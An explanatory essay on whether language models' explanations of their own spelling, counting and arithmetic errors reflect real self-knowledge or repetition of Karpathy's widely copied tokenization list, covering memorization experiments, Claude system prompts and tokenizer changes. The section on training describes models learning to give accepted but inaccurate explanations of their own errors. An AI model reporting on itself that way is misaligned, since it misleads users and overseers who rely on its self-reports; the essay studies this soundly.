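### A widely copied list

In February 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had left OpenAI the week before, published a two-hour lecture on tokenizers, which Willison recommended the same day. Karpathy also posted an image listing problems with language models. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reprints it in full. The list has eleven questions, such as why language models can't spell words, each answered "Tokenization". The last question, about the real root of suffering, is a joke.

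Other people soon copied the list from the image into text that a model could learn from. Prompt Engineering Guide's *LLM Tokenization* reproduces it, and Tegomoh (2025) shortened it for lecture slides in *13. Tokenization*. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of the lecture, also includes it. Training data drawn from web pages probably contains the list several times, although this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot learned its explanations from it.

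Karpathy qualified his claims in the lecture but not in the list. In the transcript from Solve It, he says that trouble with spelling is "usually" due to tokenization, and that worse performance in languages other than English is due to it "to a large extent". A page of study notes called *Tokenization* goes further and attributes "every" complaint about spelling, reversing strings and arithmetic to the way text is split. A model that learned from the copies could therefore sound more certain than Karpathy did in the lecture.

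The experiments on causes support some of the list's answers better than others.

| Problem on the list | Is "tokenization" the right answer? |
|---|---|
| Spelling words | The problem itself is often absent: LLaMA3-8B spelled 94 percent of its tokens correctly |
| Reversing a string | Unclear: converted byte-level models improved, but adding spelling to the embeddings did not help a small model |
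| Simple arithmetic | For some errors: grouping digits from the right removed about half of Llama-3.1-8B's, but tokens don't explain a failure to carry |
| Odd replies to "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Yes: the model had learned almost nothing about this token |

Counting letters is not on the list. A model that attributes a miscount to tokenization is applying the same explanation to another task, where the evidence only partly supports it. Tokenization would be a poor explanation for the error of the voice assistant that spelled "seventeen" aloud and still counted three e's instead of four. To give the right cause each time, a model would have to base its explanation on details of the particular error, such as whether it had already spelled the word or how its tokenizer groups digits.

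### Learning a text from fragments

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can recite a passage it never saw in training. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

The new model could still complete about 40 percent of the passages. Liu and colleagues searched the data for a few of these and found near-copies of every one. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared even five tokens in a row with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent, and much of what remained was simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

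In another experiment, the researchers tried to teach models Karpathy's list without showing them the intact text. They trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families on up to 2,000 damaged copies, in which random tokens replaced some of the real ones. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the list word for word from copies in which about half the tokens were random.

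Such concentrated training is very different from training on a list that appears occasionally in web text. But the result shows that even a tiny model can recite a fluent account of tokenization problems, so a fluent explanation isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The result also means researchers can't rule out repetition just because an exact sentence is missing from the training data.

### Training on answers about itself

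After a model has learned from web text, its developer trains it further on how to reply to users, using example conversations or ratings of its replies. Some of these conversations and replies can be about the model itself. If a user asks why the model miscounted the letters in a word, raters who have read that tokenization causes such errors will probably prefer a reply that mentions tokens, even if the model had spelled the word correctly before counting. The model would then learn which explanation people accept, without learning what caused its error.

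This is an inference from how such training works, because no company seems to have published its training examples about tokenization. It fits GradientDissenter's argument that training can teach a model to give the expected answer about itself whether or not that answer matches its internal state.

### Claude's instructions for counting

System prompts are easier to study because Anthropic publishes the ones for Claude's website and apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes prompts for three models that treat counting differently.

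| Model | Date of the prompt | Instruction about counting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October and November 2024 | Claude can count accurately only if it writes a number after each item; for a long text, it should tell the user that it can only approximate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Claude should number every word, letter or character before it answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May and July 2025 | None |

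None of these prompts mentions tokenization. The instruction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes how to count but not why counting fails, and a model can follow it without knowing the reason.

Claude could not have worked out the reason from the instruction either. Numbering the letters of a word both separates them and gives the model a running count, so the instruction would make sense whether the main problem was that the model couldn't see the letters or that it lacked room to count them.

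The Claude 3.5 prompt also describes when the model's counts will be wrong. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet warned a user that its count of a long text would be approximate, it may only have been following the prompt. A researcher who tested it on the website could easily have mistaken the warning for the model's own prediction. Anthropic notes that these prompts don't apply when developers use Claude through its API, so researchers can ask the same question with and without the prompt and compare the answers.

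Anthropic also told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its knowledge about itself was limited to the prompt and public information. This is an instruction rather than a research finding, but if it is accurate, anything the model said about its tokenizer came from public information, because the prompt doesn't discuss the tokenizer.

Anthropic may have removed the counting instruction because it had trained Claude 4 to count step by step without a reminder. This is an inference, since Anthropic's page gives no reason for the change. The company may also have found that the new model counted well enough without help, or that the instruction made simple answers too long.

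A user who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet why it numbered the letters could check its answer against the instruction in its published prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such instruction. If training replaced it, the model would have had to describe a habit it acquired in training, and users could not check that description.

Other parts of the prompts may affect how Claude talks about its errors. In the July 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic told the model to answer questions about what it is like to be Claude by discussing how it processes information, not what it feels. This encourages answers like "I read tokens." Anthropic also told it to think carefully before accepting a correction, because users sometimes make mistakes too. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told the model to own its mistakes honestly. A model can follow all of these instructions without knowing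 what caused a miscount.

### New tokenizers and old descriptions

Outsiders can usually examine a new tokenizer only after the model that uses it is released, so the public descriptions of tokenizers in that model's training text are mostly about older ones. These descriptions are correct for the new model only if the company kept the old tokenizer.

The blog post *reverse engineering the gpt 5 tokenizer* reports that OpenAI's vocabulary grew from about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 kept the larger one. If GPT-4o learned how its tokenizer splits words from articles about GPT-4, its answers would often be wrong. GPT-5 could answer correctly by repeating what people wrote about GPT-4o, without having any more information about its own processing.

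Anthropic changed its tokenizer when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and said that the same text could now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison found that the system prompt rose from 5,039 tokens with Opus 4.6 to 7,335 with the new model, or 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF that was mostly text produced only 1.08 times as many.

Claude Sonnet 5 also received a new tokenizer. Anthropic's *migration guide* for that model estimates that the same text produces about 30 percent more tokens than it did with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5.5 uses the same tokenizer as Sonnet 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same one as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *migration guides* for Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

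Such a change makes learned rules of thumb inaccurate. Suppose that a token averaged exactly four characters for Sonnet 4.6, so that a text of 4,000 characters had 1,000 tokens. With 30 percent more tokens, Sonnet 5 would receive 1,300. If it still used the old rule, the ratio of its estimate to the true count would be

1,000 / 1,300 ≈ 0.77

so its estimate would be 23 percent too low. Learning a new average would not fully solve the problem, because the increase depends on the text. With the factors that Willison measured for Opus 4.7, the old rule would give estimates between about 7 and 31 percent too low.

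The statement "I read tokens" stays true through all of these changes, but a statement about a particular split or count can become false with the next model. The model may be unable to detect that its information is out of date.

Descriptions of what models can do also go out of date. The claim that language models can't spell was already too broad for some models in 2024, and the best current models count and calculate far better than models did then. Anthropic's old prompts are on the web, so a later Claude could learn from them that it must number each item to count accurately, even if that is no longer true.

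### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes could be wrong even about the general fact. Bolmo, for example, is a byte-level model that Minixhofer and colleagues made by converting Olmo 3. Ai2, the institute behind both models, explains that Bolmo's training began with mimicking Olmo 3. If Olmo 3 had learned to say that it can't see letters, Bolmo could have learned to say the same.

Several statements that Bolmo might make about itself differ in how accurate they are.

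| Statement | Accuracy for English text |
|---|---|
| "I can't see letters" | False: the model receives one byte for each letter |
| "I read tokens" | False of the input, although the model then groups the bytes into patches that mostly follow the old token boundaries |
| "I read letters" | True of the input but incomplete, because the largest part of the model works on the patches |

The last statement could also be incomplete for a byte-level model that has no built-in patches. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that such models learn to divide text into their own segments, with certain positions collecting information about the surrounding text. They could restrict up to a quarter of the middle layers to these positions without reducing the models' performance on other tasks. A model can thus receive every letter separately and still do part of its processing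 on larger units.

No one seems to have published the results of asking a byte-level model how it reads text. Bolmo and Olmo 3 would suit such a test well because they share most of their network but receive different input. Researchers could ask both models whether they receive single letters, without telling either which model it is. If both gave the same answer, it would probably come from what Olmo 3 had learned. If only Bolmo answered yes, its answer might depend on its actual input, unless its additional training had described the change. Bolmo was trained to mimic Olmo 3, which makes that result less likely, so a wrong answer from Bolmo would not prove that byte-level models in general can't detect how they read.

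### Questions that training text cannot answer

To tell whether a model is introspecting or repeating what it has read, researchers need questions whose answers it could not have read. Many such questions can be written about a new, unpublished tokenizer. For example, researchers could use Anthropic's token-counting service to search for pairs of passages that two of Claude's tokenizers rank differently by token count.

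Suppose passages A and B are equally long in characters. Sonnet 4.6's tokenizer splits A into 100 tokens and B into 120, while Sonnet 5's splits A into 146 and B into 130. Researchers would turn off extended reasoning and ask each model which passage has more tokens.

| Source of the answer | Sonnet 4.6 answers | Sonnet 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | No preference | No preference |
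| A general idea of which texts take more tokens | The same passage as Sonnet 5 | The same passage as Sonnet 4.6 |
| Information about the older tokenizer | B | B |
| Information about its own tokenizer | B | A |

A single pair would prove little, since a model has an even chance of guessing right. But if each model was usually right about its own tokens and usually wrong about the other's over hundreds of pairs, repeating public writing would not explain the result well. General knowledge about tokenizers and articles about older versions of Claude would both lead the two models to the same answer.

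The researchers would still need to check that Anthropic had not trained the models on token counts. If it had, a model could have learned from those labels to estimate the counts for its own tokenizer, without any access to the tokens in its input. With an open model, researchers could avoid this problem by converting it themselves. Converting Olmo 3 to bytes took little training, so a team could in principle give copies of one model different tokenizers and leave all mention of them out of the training text.

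Success on this test would rule out repetition but not memory, since a model processes its own tokens throughout training and might have learned how many tokens certain words usually have. To rule out memory too, researchers would have to split the same passage into tokens in different ways and check whether the model's answer changes.
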